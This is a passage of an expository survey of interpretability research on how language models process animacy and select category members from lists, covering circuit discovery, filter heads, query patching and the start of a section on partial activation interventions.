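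*When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) tested how well ten language models had learned the distinction between animate and inanimate. Given BLiMP pairs such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses", the models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 86% for people. But a model could pass this test just by associating "kissed" with words like "boys". Hanna and colleagues therefore also used stories in which an object behaves like a person, so that the object's usual associations give the wrong answer.

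In an earlier Dutch experiment, people heard stories such as one in which a nurse consoles an oar after a boating accident. They first responded to "oar" with a strong N400, a brain response to words that don't fit their context. By the third mention, the response was no stronger than for "sailor". The models' surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, fell in much the same way, but in most models it still differed significantly between the two words at the third mention.

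Repetition alone could explain that result, because models readily copy words that have already occurred. A second set of stories avoided this problem by ending with an adjective that had not yet appeared. One was about a diamond who likes to eat erasers and sing songs. After "The diamond was quite", the models gave "valuable" a higher probability than "foolish" when the story was absent, but adding the story reversed the order. In the larger models, the adjective suited to a person was the more likely one in over 90% of the stories.

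The models adapted less reliably to very short contexts. *Language models' processing of animacy*, a summary of the same study, gives single-sentence examples in which they adapted and others in which they did not. After "The firewood replied and was very", the likely next words included "helpful" and "friendly", but after "The road gulped and became very", they included "narrow" and "wide".

### Heads that match nouns with verbs

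An early search for the components behind such word restrictions considered only attention heads. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences about a butler who shattered either a plate or a letter. This contrast depends on the same kind of knowledge about which nouns suit a verb, though it is not a contrast in animacy. In 18 heads, the verb attended more to the plausible noun than to the implausible one in over 70% of comparisons, whether the noun was the verb's own object or an unrelated noun elsewhere in the sentence. The heads were spread over most of the model's layers, and two of them favored the plausible noun 95% of the time.

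Ryu set the heads to zero to test whether they affected the model's predictions. In the intact model, the verb was an estimated 4.8 bits more surprising after an implausible object than after a plausible one. Removing the 18 heads reduced this difference to 0.8 bits, which was no longer statistically significant. Removing 18 random heads left an average difference of 2.4 bits, so the selected heads seemed to matter specifically to plausibility.

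But most of the loss came from head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0), which was not especially good at picking out the plausible noun. Ryu found that removing this head raised the model's average surprisal on a Hans Christian Andersen story from 5.47 to 7.27 bits per token. For 95% of heads, the change was less than 0.1 bits. Head 0.10 therefore matters to prediction in general, so the loss of sensitivity to plausibility was partly a side effect. The random control did little to rule this out, because a random set of 18 heads includes head 0.10 only one time in eight.

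### Prompts that call for a person or a storm

Ryu's search left out the MLPs, but Punzo and colleagues searched the full graph of attention heads and MLPs for an animacy circuit. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the", all of the form "The [noun] was [verb] by the".

Punzo and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for ten sets of words, each for a different subject, such as buildings, vehicles, food or legal documents. Each set had 20 nouns, ten verbs for human agents and ten for inanimate causes. Combining them gives 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 prompt pairs per subject, or 20,000 in total. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each prompt made sense, and kept the 16,305 pairs in which it gave "Yes" a probability above 0.90 for both prompts. Of these, 9,532 had nouns and verbs that were single tokens in all four of the models they planned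 to study.

Despite this number, the pairs contain at most 100 verbs of each kind, so a circuit found with one sample of pairs is then evaluated mostly on the same verbs. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that testing on unseen verbs or subjects would give stronger evidence.

Punzo and colleagues took the possible answers from WordNet, a database that groups the senses of English words. A noun went into the animate set only if all its noun senses referred to people, as with "officer" and "farmer", and into the inanimate set only if all its senses were events, phenomena, states, artefacts, substances or natural objects. After they removed words that a model's tokenizer would split, each set had between 401 and 450 words, depending on the model. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure, but arranges nouns on a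 scale with humans at the top and animals lower down. Punzo and colleagues kept only the extremes of this scale, so their circuits concern people and inanimate causes, and might classify a dog as either animate or inanimate.

A model passed a pair if its average logit difference between the two sets was positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. GPT-2 small passed 49.5% of the pairs, Llama 3.2 3B 49.7%, Gemma 3 4B 45.9% and Qwen 3 4B 45.1%. If both signs were random, a model would pass 25%.

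A model that fails a pair hasn't necessarily ignored the verb, since a constant preference for one set of words can also cause a failure. Some pairs are ambiguous. Every model passed the pair "The program was reviewed by the" and "The program was encrypted by the", but the two scores differed by at most 0.1 logits, which is reasonable because people also encrypt programs. The scores for "The tree was planted by the" and "The tree was choked by the" differed by 3.3 to 5.2 logits.

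Punzo and colleagues used only the pairs that each model passed. They used 500 of these to find the circuit and the remaining 3,800 to 4,234 to test it. The circuits can therefore help explain why the models succeed on these pairs, but not why they fail on the others.

### How large are the circuits?

Punzo and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and chose the smallest circuit they tried that reached 85% faithfulness. They counted the connections from one component to a head's query, key and value inputs as a single edge. In the table, "nodes" are the heads and MLPs in the circuit, plus the input and the logits. "Accuracy" is the share of test pairs on which the circuit had the right preference.

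| Model | Edges | Nodes | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 109 | 86% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 508 | 92% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 156 | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 668 | 86% | 98% |

Qwen's circuit has only 1.74% of the model's edges, while the other models' circuits have 7% to 13%, but it still has about nine times as many edges as GPT-2's. The percentage is small because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and Qwen has far more components.

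None of these circuits is small by the usual standard. GPT-2's circuit contains about 3,100 of the graph's 32,491 edges, counting query, key and value edges separately. That is nearly 10%, about twice the usual upper limit for a circuit. The circuit also includes 109 of the graph's 158 nodes, leaving out only about a third.

The exact circuit sizes depend on which sizes the researchers tested. Each of the larger sizes was more than a third bigger than the one before, and those tested in GPT-2 included 995 and 1,342 edges. Llama's circuit reached 92% faithfulness, so a somewhat smaller circuit, between two of the tested sizes, might have been enough.

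Punzo and colleagues suggest that processing animacy requires more of the model than copying a name does because animacy combines word meaning, the plausibility of events and expectations about likely agents. The score may also contribute to the difference, since reproducing an average preference over more than 800 nouns could require more components than reproducing a preference between two names.

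The search gave consistent results on these prompts. Punzo and colleagues repeated it with three random samples, and the resulting circuits had an IoU of 0.8 to 1.0. When they repeated it with only the 3,076 pairs that all four models passed, the new circuits had an IoU of 0.84 to 0.91 with the originals in three models and 0.70 in Qwen. Qwen's figure is lower mostly because its two circuits differ in size, since 8,594 of the new circuit's 8,836 edges were also in the original.

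Random sets of the same number of edges recovered essentially none of the behaviour, even when Punzo and colleagues matched them to the circuit by layer and edge type where possible. A circuit can easily pass this test, because random edges are unlikely to include the main connections through which the verb affects the output. Together, the tests make it unlikely that the circuits are an accident of sampling, but they don't show that the circuits respond to animacy rather than some other difference between the verbs.

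### How the verb affects the next noun

Punzo and colleagues summarised each component's importance by adding up the absolute scores of all its edges. MLPs had much higher totals than attention heads. The MLP in layer 0 (MLP 0) had by far the highest total in GPT-2 and narrowly the highest in Llama. It tied for the highest with MLP 5 in Gemma and with MLP 23 in Qwen.

Yet MLP 0's own output hardly changed the logits for people relative to those for inanimate things. The largest direct contributions came mostly from MLPs in later layers. A plausible explanation is that MLP 0 processes the verb, attention heads carry the result towards the end of the prompt, and later MLPs use it to raise the logits of one set of nouns.

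The evidence for the middle step is clearest in Llama. In heads 1.3 and 3.18, "by" attends strongly to the verb. In head 27.13, the final "the" attends mainly to "by". Information about the verb could therefore travel first to "by" and then to "the".

This cannot be Llama's only route. Layer 27 is its last layer, so head 27.13 can pass information only to the final MLP and the logits. If an earlier MLP responds to the verb at the final "the", another head must already have brought the information there.

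The other models don't show the same clear sequence. Gemma's 20 highest-ranked edges involve only two heads. In one of them, 3.0, "by" attends strongly to the verb, but there is no clear second stage. Several of GPT-2's later heads attend mostly to the beginning of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink, while some earlier heads seem to move information from the verb to "by". In Qwen, most of the heads are in layer 0 and attend mainly to their own token. Since only attention can move information between positions, other heads must bring the verb's information to the end of the prompt, so Qwen's 20 highest-ranked edges are not a complete mechanism.

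In all four models, the attention patterns looked very similar for verbs like "inspected" and verbs like "flooded". The heads seem to collect different information from the same positions. In indirect object identification (IOI), by contrast, earlier heads change which name the name mover heads attend to.

The two-stage route in Llama is still a hypothesis, because attention patterns show where a head reads from but not whether that information affects the output. Path patching could test the hypothesis by replacing only what head 27.13 receives from "by" and measuring the change in the preference for people.

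### Why removing 20 edges is so damaging

Punzo and colleagues next tested whether the full model depends on the edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. They replaced the values on the top 20 edges with those from the corrupted prompt and left the rest of the model intact. For comparison, they did the same with successive blocks of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, and with 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The table shows how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores remained for the most damaging set of each kind.

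| Model | Top 20 edges | Worst block of 20 | Worst random set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 58.3% | 74.9% |

The models clearly depend far more on the top 20 edges than on other edges, but the result has a fairly simple explanation. One of the most important edges runs from the input to MLP 0. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so corrupting this edge gives MLP 0 the word "flooded" when the prompt contains "inspected". If later components rely on MLP 0 for information about the verb, they will shift the model's output towards words like "storm". The edge is necessary because it carries information about the verb, and it would be just as necessary for any other judgement that depends on the verb.

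Ryu's check on ordinary text would help less here, because replacing values with those from a closely matched prompt does much less general damage than setting a head to zero. A better control would test another property of the verb. "Flooded", for example, should make words related to water more likely. If removing the 20 edges also abolished that effect, the edges would be involved in reading verbs in general. If the effect survived, the case for an animacy mechanism would be much stronger. Punzo and colleagues did not run such a control.

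Corrupting 20 lower-ranked edges was less damaging but could still remove between 26% and 42% of the effect, depending on the model. Edges outside the top 20 therefore also make important contributions to the judgement.

### Could the search for a backup have succeeded?

To look for backups like those in IOI, Punzo and colleagues also removed the animacy circuit and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining graph. No new circuit reached 0.1% faithfulness. When they removed only the top 20 edges and searched again, the best circuits reached 2.4% in GPT-2, 3.3% in Llama, 5.6% in Gemma and 1.6% in Qwen. They conclude that the models have no strong, compact backup under these conditions.

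But the earlier test had already largely determined this result. Without the top 20 edges, the whole remaining model retained only 1.4%, 3.1%, 5.6% and 1.5% of the effect, respectively. Any new circuit is part of this remaining model, so it could do better than the whole only by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, and the best circuits did only slightly better.

Suppose several late MLPs can each produce the preference for people, so one might serve as a backup for another, but all of them depend on MLP 0 for information about the verb. Removing the edge from the input to MLP 0 would disable them all, and the search would find no backup. The search for a backup to the full circuit has the same problem, because removing the full circuit also removes its most important input edges. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against redundancy in the later stages, where backups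 for a category judgement would be most interesting.

A fairer search would leave the input edges and MLP 0 intact, remove the main later MLPs or their edges to the logits, and check whether other components become more important. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in IOI in a similar way, by disabling the name mover heads. Punzo and colleagues accept that their search can't rule out redundancy spread over many edges, or backups that appear only with another objective or set of prompts.

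### Do the circuits work with other sentences and names?

Punzo and colleagues tested the original circuits in three new settings. The first used 1,000 BLiMP prompts such as "Amanda was respected by some", with the same common nouns as possible answers. The second kept the original pairs but replaced the common nouns with about 100 names of people and about 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. They deleted the final "the" so that each prompt ended in "by", and used only the first token of each name. The third combined the BLiMP prompts with the names. The table compares the full model's accuracy with the circuit's.

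| Model | BLiMP prompts, common nouns: full model / circuit | Original prompts, names: full model / circuit | BLiMP prompts, names: full model / circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85% / 95% | 100% / 69% | 86% / 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% / 91% | 100% / 89% | 94% / 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% / 70% | 100% / 83% | 84% / 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84% / 33% | 100% / 79% | 94% / 52% |

The full models score 100% in the second setting only because Punzo and colleagues again kept just the pairs that each model passed.

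They interpret the results as showing that the circuits usually still work when either the sentences or the possible answers change, but not when both do. This fits Llama well but fits Gemma less well, whose circuit lost 22 percentage points on the BLiMP prompts with common nouns. Qwen's circuit did badly even though only the sentences had changed.

The BLiMP results are hard to interpret because the correct answer is always a person. A circuit that always favours people would score 100%, whatever the verb, and one that always favours things would score 0%. GPT-2's circuit scored 95% with common nouns and 5% with names, as one would expect if its preference were fixed for each word list. Accuracy can't show whether the circuit has stopped distinguishing between verbs or still responds to them from a different baseline.

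Faithfulness might have helped, but measuring it requires a corrupted prompt, which the BLiMP prompts don't have. Punzo and colleagues report faithfulness of 86% to 92% for these two settings, but these figures are the same as in the original task, so they don't measure transfer.

The second setting is more informative because it has both clean and corrupted prompts. There, the original circuits carried over quite well in Llama (91% faithfulness) and Gemma (79%), but only partly in Qwen (60%) and GPT-2 (53%). The Llama result is based on few examples, since the model succeeded on only 926 pairs with names, compared with 4,734 with common nouns.

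Punzo and colleagues also searched for new circuits in this setting. At their most faithful sizes, these circuits were 92% to 96% accurate. The smallest new circuits with at least 85% faithfulness had an IoU with the originals of 0.68 in Gemma, 0.42 in GPT-2 and 0.36 in Qwen. In Llama, the IoU was only 0.08 because the original circuit was much larger, but it contained 1,272 of the new circuit's 1,358 edges.

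The models therefore seem to use many of the same edges for names and common nouns. This overlap would be expected if the models represented "a person comes next" in a form that could affect either kind of word. But the two settings also use the same verbs, so some of the shared edges may only process the verb before the circuits diverge.

### Animacy or verb class?

Punzo and colleagues found that verbs for human agents and verbs for inanimate causes were already distinct at the input to layer 0. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all four models, the two kinds of verb formed clearly separate groups along the first two directions. No attention head or MLP has processed the prompt at this point, so the vectors contain only the verb's embedding and, in GPT-2, its position. The separation therefore comes from the words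 themselves.

The circuit could therefore work in at least two ways. It might convert the class of the verb into a general signal that a person is likely to come next, which other clues to animacy could also produce. Or it might have no general signal, only many separate associations, such as "flooded" with "storm" and "inspected" with "engineer". The verbs also differ in other ways, since many of those for inanimate causes describe damage. All these accounts are compatible with high faithfulness, stable circuits and a strong effect from removing the edges that process the verb.

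Animacy affects English in large part by restricting which nouns can go with which verbs, so a circuit that applies these restrictions is relevant to animacy even if it has no general animacy signal. But "animacy circuit" suggests something broader, and evidence for that would have to come from prompts in which the clue is not the verb.

One possibility is to vary the animacy of the nouns in a sentence and see how its grammar changes. In *Beyond Binary Animacy* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2025), five English speakers described pictures with phrases such as "the man who's being punched by the woman" (passive) or "the man that the woman is punching" (active). They chose the passive 96% of the time when both nouns were animate, but only 63% of the time when a woman was punching a sandbag.

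Li and colleagues then compared the surprisal of active and passive versions in four language models. The choices of DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, correlated with the human speakers' choices at 0.98, while GPT-Neo's correlated at -0.66. Both correlations are rough because each is based on only four averages, one for each combination of animate and inanimate nouns. Li and colleagues also argue that the training data alone can't explain the effect, because the frequencies in a sample of web text didn't match it. But the sample contained only about 107 relevant clauses, of which about five had two animate nouns.

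In 2026, the same three researchers studied GPT-2 small and, according to Punzo and colleagues, identified attention heads that mediate animacy's effect on the choice between active and passive. In this task, the model uses the animacy of nouns to choose a grammatical structure, which is almost the reverse of predicting a noun from a verb. If the same heads also mattered in GPT-2's circuit for predicting nouns, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism for animacy. Punzo and colleagues describe the two studies as complementary but don't compare the heads.

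The stories about oars and diamonds would be an even more direct test. A researcher could compare a story in which a diamond sings with a matched one in which it lies in a drawer, ending both with "The diamond was quite". Because the final words are identical, the model could not rely on the class of the last verb or the usual properties of diamonds. If patching the animacy circuit's later MLPs shifted the prediction from "valuable" to "foolish", that would be good evidence that the circuit represents animacy in context. If patching had no effect, the circuit would more likely be specific to verbs such as "inspected" and "flooded".

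## How does a model pick category members out of a list?

The animacy experiments do not show whether a model has a general signal for a category that it can apply to any word. List prompts allow a more direct test, because a researcher can move the category from one prompt to another and check whether the model picks a different item. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran this test on Llama-70B, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. A typical prompt listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then told the model to find the fruit and ended with "Answer:". The model should continue with "Peach".

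They found a group of attention heads, mostly in the middle of the model's 80 layers, that attend from the end of the prompt to the item that fits the question. They call these filter heads, after the "filter" function in programming, which returns the items in a list that meet a condition such as "is this a fruit?" In their account, earlier layers first add information about each item at the item's own position. The filter heads then select an item, and later parts of the model turn the selection into an answer. The filter heads therefore depend on earlier layers for the knowledge that a peach is a fruit.

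### Moving a query from one prompt to another

An attention head's output at position $t$ is

$$a_t=\sum_{i\le t}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_tK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)_{\!i}\,h_i\,W_{OV}$$

where $q_t$ is the query at that position, $K$ holds the keys of all positions up to $t$, $d$ is the length of the query, $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and $W_{OV}$ converts it into what the head copies. The softmax turns the matches between query and keys into shares of attention that add up to one. For example, if a query scored 4 with "Peach" and 0 with each of four other items, "Peach" would get about 93% of the attention these five items receive.

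The query affects only where the head looks, so replacing it while leaving the keys alone tests whether it carries the condition. The experiment has three runs, as in ordinary activation patching:

1. **Source run.** The model has to find the fruit in "Cherry, Knife, Pants, Ambulance". The researcher saves the head's query at the last token.
2. **Destination run.** The model has to find the vehicle in a different list: binder, peach, watch, scooter, phone. The head attends to "Scooter".
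3. **Patched run.** The model processes the second prompt again, but with the query from the first.

In the patched run, head 35.19 (head 19 in layer 35) attended to "Peach". Its prompt still asked for a vehicle, and "Peach" wasn't in the source prompt, so the head seems to have applied the source prompt's condition to a new list.

If the query carries the condition, the keys should carry the properties of the items. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by also exchanging the keys of two items, such as the peach and the watch. The model should then choose the watch, which now has the peach's key, even though a watch is neither a fruit nor a vehicle. The model ranked the expected item first in 78% of cases.

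### Choosing the heads and scoring them

Patching a single head usually didn't change the model's answer. Head 35.19 had the largest effect, raising the logit of the new target by about 3.5, but most other filter heads raised it by less than 0.1. When only one head has the fruit query, the others still have the vehicle query, and backup components may also counteract the change.

Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a set of heads to patch simultaneously, using a learned mask that determines whether each head's query comes from the source run or the destination run. They trained the mask on 1,024 examples to raise the logit of the target item and lower the average logit of the other items, with a penalty on the number of heads. Masks for finding circuits are usually trained to preserve the model's answer, but this one was trained to change it to the target item. The trained mask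 selected 79 of the model's 5,120 heads. Choosing the same number of heads by their attention patterns, or by their individual patching effects, produced a less effective set.

The causality score measures how well the selected heads work together. It is the share of prompt pairs in which patching all their queries makes the target item more probable than every other item in the list. For object categories the score was 0.863, or 442 of 512 pairs. The original answers to the two prompts and the target were always three different items, so copying the source answer or leaving the destination answer unchanged would count as a failure. The score covers only items in the list, so a success doesn't guarantee that the model would write the target.

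Two details of the procedure raised the scores. The queries also carried some information about the answer's position in the source list, and in some failures the model chose the item at the same position in the new list. Averaging the query over versions of the source prompt that put the answer in different places removed much of this information and raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. Sen Sharma and colleagues also patched the last two tokens ("Answer" and the colon), in case the model began filtering before the colon. Patching only the colon still gave a score of 0.819.

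### How far does the query transfer?

The 79 heads were found using prompts about types of object, such as fruit and vehicles. The table shows how well heads found this way worked for other kinds of question in four models. "With reminder" means that the prompt began with an instruction such as "Recall the nationality of these people".

| Question | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
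| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Country, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Rhyming word | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

The professions result is the most impressive because the heads were found using examples like bananas and buses, yet they also worked for questions such as which of several people is an actor. The near-zero score for rhymes shows that the heads are not a general mechanism for choosing from lists. Their attention patterns also failed to pick out the right item in examples involving alphabetical order or counting letters.

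Nationality and landmarks fall in between. The reminder comes before the list, so it can change what the model computes at each item. Its benefit suggests that the filter heads often fail because the relevant fact is not yet available at the item's position. A model may not retrieve Jet Li's nationality when it processes his name unless the prompt makes nationality relevant.

Wording mattered much less. In Gemma-27B, queries moved between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts scored 0.76 to 0.85, about the same as queries moved between two English prompts. Switching between a one-line list and a bulleted list also made little difference. Llama-70B was similarly robust, and its score stayed near 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list.

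### Does the query carry a category or an answer?

A query from a prompt whose answer is "Plum" might encode the plum instead of the condition "is this a fruit?". It would still match "Apple" better than "Watch", because apples resemble plums. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by taking queries from source prompts that asked for a category but contained no member of it. The causality score was still 0.80, so the effect does not depend on copying an answer from the source prompt.

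The queries can also be combined. When a list contained only one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle, adding the query for "find the fruit" to the query for "find the vehicle" made the model choose that item in 65% of cases. The combined query is less reliable than a single query, but its success would be hard to explain if each query simply encoded one remembered object.

Such transfer is stronger evidence than showing that a head is necessary and that a probe can read the task from it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, dates and times. Removing five heads damaged Qwen's ability to add and subtract clock times, and restoring the most important one within the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its removal. But moving that head's activation from an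 addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, less than the 1.34 increase from using an activation from another subtraction prompt. The head therefore carried something about the prompt, but not a transferable instruction to add. Quirke did not test filter heads or category selection, so these results don't conflict with the transfer found in filter heads, but they show that such transfer can't be taken for granted.

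Query patching has had a less complete effect in another task. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-14B's activations shifted its answers to questions about characters' beliefs. Restoring the original queries in 26 heads undid 21% of the shift in one type of story and 58% in another, compared with 5% and 7% for control heads. Much of the effect in that task must have travelled by routes other than these queries.

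### Which list tasks need filter heads?

Choosing one item is only one use of a category. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared six tasks and searched for a separate set of heads for each. They then disabled each set by forcing its heads, at the last token, to attend only to the marker that opens the text. This stopped the heads from carrying information from the list or the question to the last token, where the model answers. The table shows the model's remaining accuracy on prompts it had answered correctly when intact.

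| Task | Heads | Filter heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Choose the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Choose the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The four selection tasks clearly depend on these heads. When the answer is a letter, disabling the heads lowers accuracy below the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six letters, so it must do more than remove information about which item matches. It may also interfere with producing a letter at all, or push the model towards a particular wrong one.

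Heads found for one selection task mostly worked for the others, with causality scores of at least 0.7, except for those found with lettered options. But queries from prompts that asked for the first or last match worked well only within their own task and poorly in other tasks, perhaps because they combine the category with the instruction to choose the first or last item.

Counting seems to share only part of this mechanism. Heads found for counting worked to some extent in the selection tasks, but heads found for selection did not work for counting. The heads found for detecting whether a match exists had little causal effect even on that task. A model can therefore answer "How many vehicles are in this list?" and "Do you see a vehicle?" largely without the heads it needs to name the vehicle.

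Filter heads also differ from previously described types of head. Function vector heads, for example, carry information about a task that the model infers from worked examples. Only 7 of the 79 function vector heads in Llama-70B were also filter heads. Patching their queries gave a causality score of only 0.002, though disabling them still reduced accuracy to 88%. Comparing causality scores favours the filter heads, because the mask selected them for nearly the same effect that the score measures. Disabling each set of heads is a fairer comparison, and disabling the filter heads reduced accuracy far more.

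### When the question comes before the list

All these results come from prompts that put the question after the list. A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the model has to process "Peach" before the question specifies a fruit or a vehicle. If the question came first, the model could check each item against the requested category while processing it, and store the result at the item's position.

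Llama-70B answered 99.3% of object questions correctly whether the question came before or after the list. But when the question came first in both the source and destination prompts, the causality score of the filter heads dropped almost to zero. In Gemma-27B, it fell from 0.824 to 0.055.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was marking the matching item in advance. To erase any such mark, they first replaced each item's residual stream at every layer with the values the same word has in a neutral text. This keeps the meaning of "Peach" but removes any result of comparing it with the question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last.

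Sen Sharma and colleagues then moved the mark to a different item. In their example, a question asking for a fruit comes before the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". They replaced the activations at "Monkey" with those from a prompt that asked for an animal, where "Monkey" was the right answer. They replaced the activations at every other item with those from prompts in which that item was wrong, so that only "Monkey" carried a mark. For example, the activations at "Watch" came from a prompt that asked for furniture.

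At the same time, they patched the residual stream at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with values from a prompt that asked a different question. When this second patch was in an early layer, the model consistently chose "Monkey", although neither question was about animals. In late layers, the patch carried over the answer already computed for the other prompt. When the question came after the list, replacing the items' activations made almost no difference.

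The monkey's mark came from a question about animals but worked in a prompt about fruit, so the model seems to store something like "this item matches" rather than "this item is a fruit". Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two strategies to lazy evaluation in programming, which postpones a calculation until the result is needed, and eager evaluation, which does it as soon as possible.

The model does not switch completely from one strategy to the other. It still answered 46% of the question-first prompts correctly after the marks were erased, and queries taken from question-first prompts had some effect in question-last ones. Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger in Gemma-27B, where queries from question-last prompts had a causality score of 0.412 in question-first ones. The filter heads can therefore still influence the answer in question-first prompts if they receive a strong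 enough query.

These findings make it misleading to call the 79 heads "the mechanism" for picking a fruit from a list, because the model's strategy depends on where the question appears. With question-last prompts, the heads are necessary and their queries transfer across languages, but with question-first prompts the same queries hardly matter. A researcher who used only question-last prompts would not have found the other strategy by adding more lists, categories and languages, because none of these changes affects what information is available to the model when it processes each item.

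Models may also be able to compare items with a condition that comes later only when the condition is fairly simple. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the answer options came before the passage, models that process text from left to right scored much worse, almost as badly as they did without the passage. Models that can also use later words to interpret earlier ones showed little difference. For these questions, Llama-style models seem to rely heavily on processing the options after the relevant information, whereas a model can identify a peach as a fruit before it processes the question.

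### Using queries as category detectors

A filter head's query can also serve as a classifier. To find out whether a vector $h$ from the residual stream represents an animal, a vehicle or something else, the researcher collects a query $q_c$ from a prompt that asks for each category $c$, and chooses the category with the best match:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\; q_c\cdot(W_K h)$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix the head uses to compute keys. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this with head 35.19 on 238 objects in 16 categories, and report strong accuracy. The method requires no labelled training set, unlike an ordinary probe.

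It also avoids part of the usual objection to probes, because the queries come from a head that the model uses to select category members. But a match doesn't show that the model is using the category in the text under examination. For example, "peach" may match the fruit query in a story where it doesn't matter that a peach is a fruit.

The heads' attention may also help detect properties of whole sentences. Sen Sharma and colleagues split a text into statements and added the question "Which of the above statements are false?". In their examples, the filter heads attended to the last token of each false statement, such as the claim that the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote *The God Delusion*. They found similar patterns for negative sentences in reviews. These are a few illustrative cases without an error rate, so they don't show that the method can detect false statements reliably. The heads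 can also only pick out statements that the model itself represents as false.

### One direction for each category

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the part of the query and key vectors that carries the category. They studied filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, which extends the finding to a third family of models. In each model, they chose the three heads that attended most strongly to items of the requested category, and computed

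$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}\big]$$

where $q$ is the query at the last token and $k$ the key of an item. The first average covers items that belong to the requested category, and the second covers the other items in the list. Anything that affects both kinds of item equally cancels out, so the difference shows which directions in the query and key vectors distinguish a match.

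For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the difference had a rank of 1, meaning that one direction in the query space and one in the key space accounted for nearly all of it. A rank of 1 is expected if the query is almost the same in every prompt that asks for fruit. The formula then reduces to that query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, which has rank 1 however the model represents fruit.

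The intervention is better evidence. Lee and colleagues took an item that matched the question and one that did not, and swapped only the parts of their keys that lay along the five category directions. This moved much of the head's attention from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal, and had far more effect than swapping the parts along five random directions. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use information outside the category directions. They measured only attention, so it is unknown how often such a small change would alter the model's answer.

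In a related experiment with Llama-70B, Sen Sharma and colleagues split each head's query–key calculation into separate components and learned which ones to patch. Patching only the selected components of the filter heads gave a causality score of 0.766 for objects and 0.752 for professions, without averaging over answer positions. Most of the effect of replacing the whole query therefore seems to come from a limited part of it.

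## Can a category be changed without changing the rest of a word's meaning?

If a researcher replaces the whole residual stream at "Amsterdam" with its value at "Australia", the model may well call Amsterdam a country, but it will probably also give Amsterdam a new continent and a new currency, because the patch copies everything the activation encodes. Patching a whole MLP or attention head has the same drawback. To find out whether a model stores a word's category separately from its other properties, researchers have to patch only part of an activation.

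### Swapping part of an activation

In 2020, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used a forerunner of these methods to study lexical entailment, the relation between words that lets a reader infer "the child is holding a plant" from "the child is holding a flower". Negation reverses the inference, since a child who isn't holding a plant isn't holding a flower either. They hypothesized that a model first works out how the two words are related and then accounts for any negation. They tested this with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from the run on one input (the source) into the run on another (the base). This is a form of activation patching in which researchers predict which copies should change the model's verdict if the value represents the relation between the words. They concluded that the models followed this scheme only partially.

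Those experiments moved whole vectors, while later methods move only part of each vector and differ in how they divide it. Let $z$ be the activation in the base run, $z'$ the activation in the source run and $\tilde z$ the patched result.

Differential binary masking (DBM) selects individual coordinates:

$$\tilde z = z+\pi\odot(z'-z)$$

Here $\pi$ holds one weight per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The researcher trains and rounds the weights in the same way as the learned masks used to find circuits. A mask can isolate a category only if the model represents that category in particular coordinates.

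Distributed alignment search (DAS) drops that assumption and looks for a subspace, a set of directions that may each combine many coordinates:

$$\tilde z = z+W^\top W(z'-z)$$

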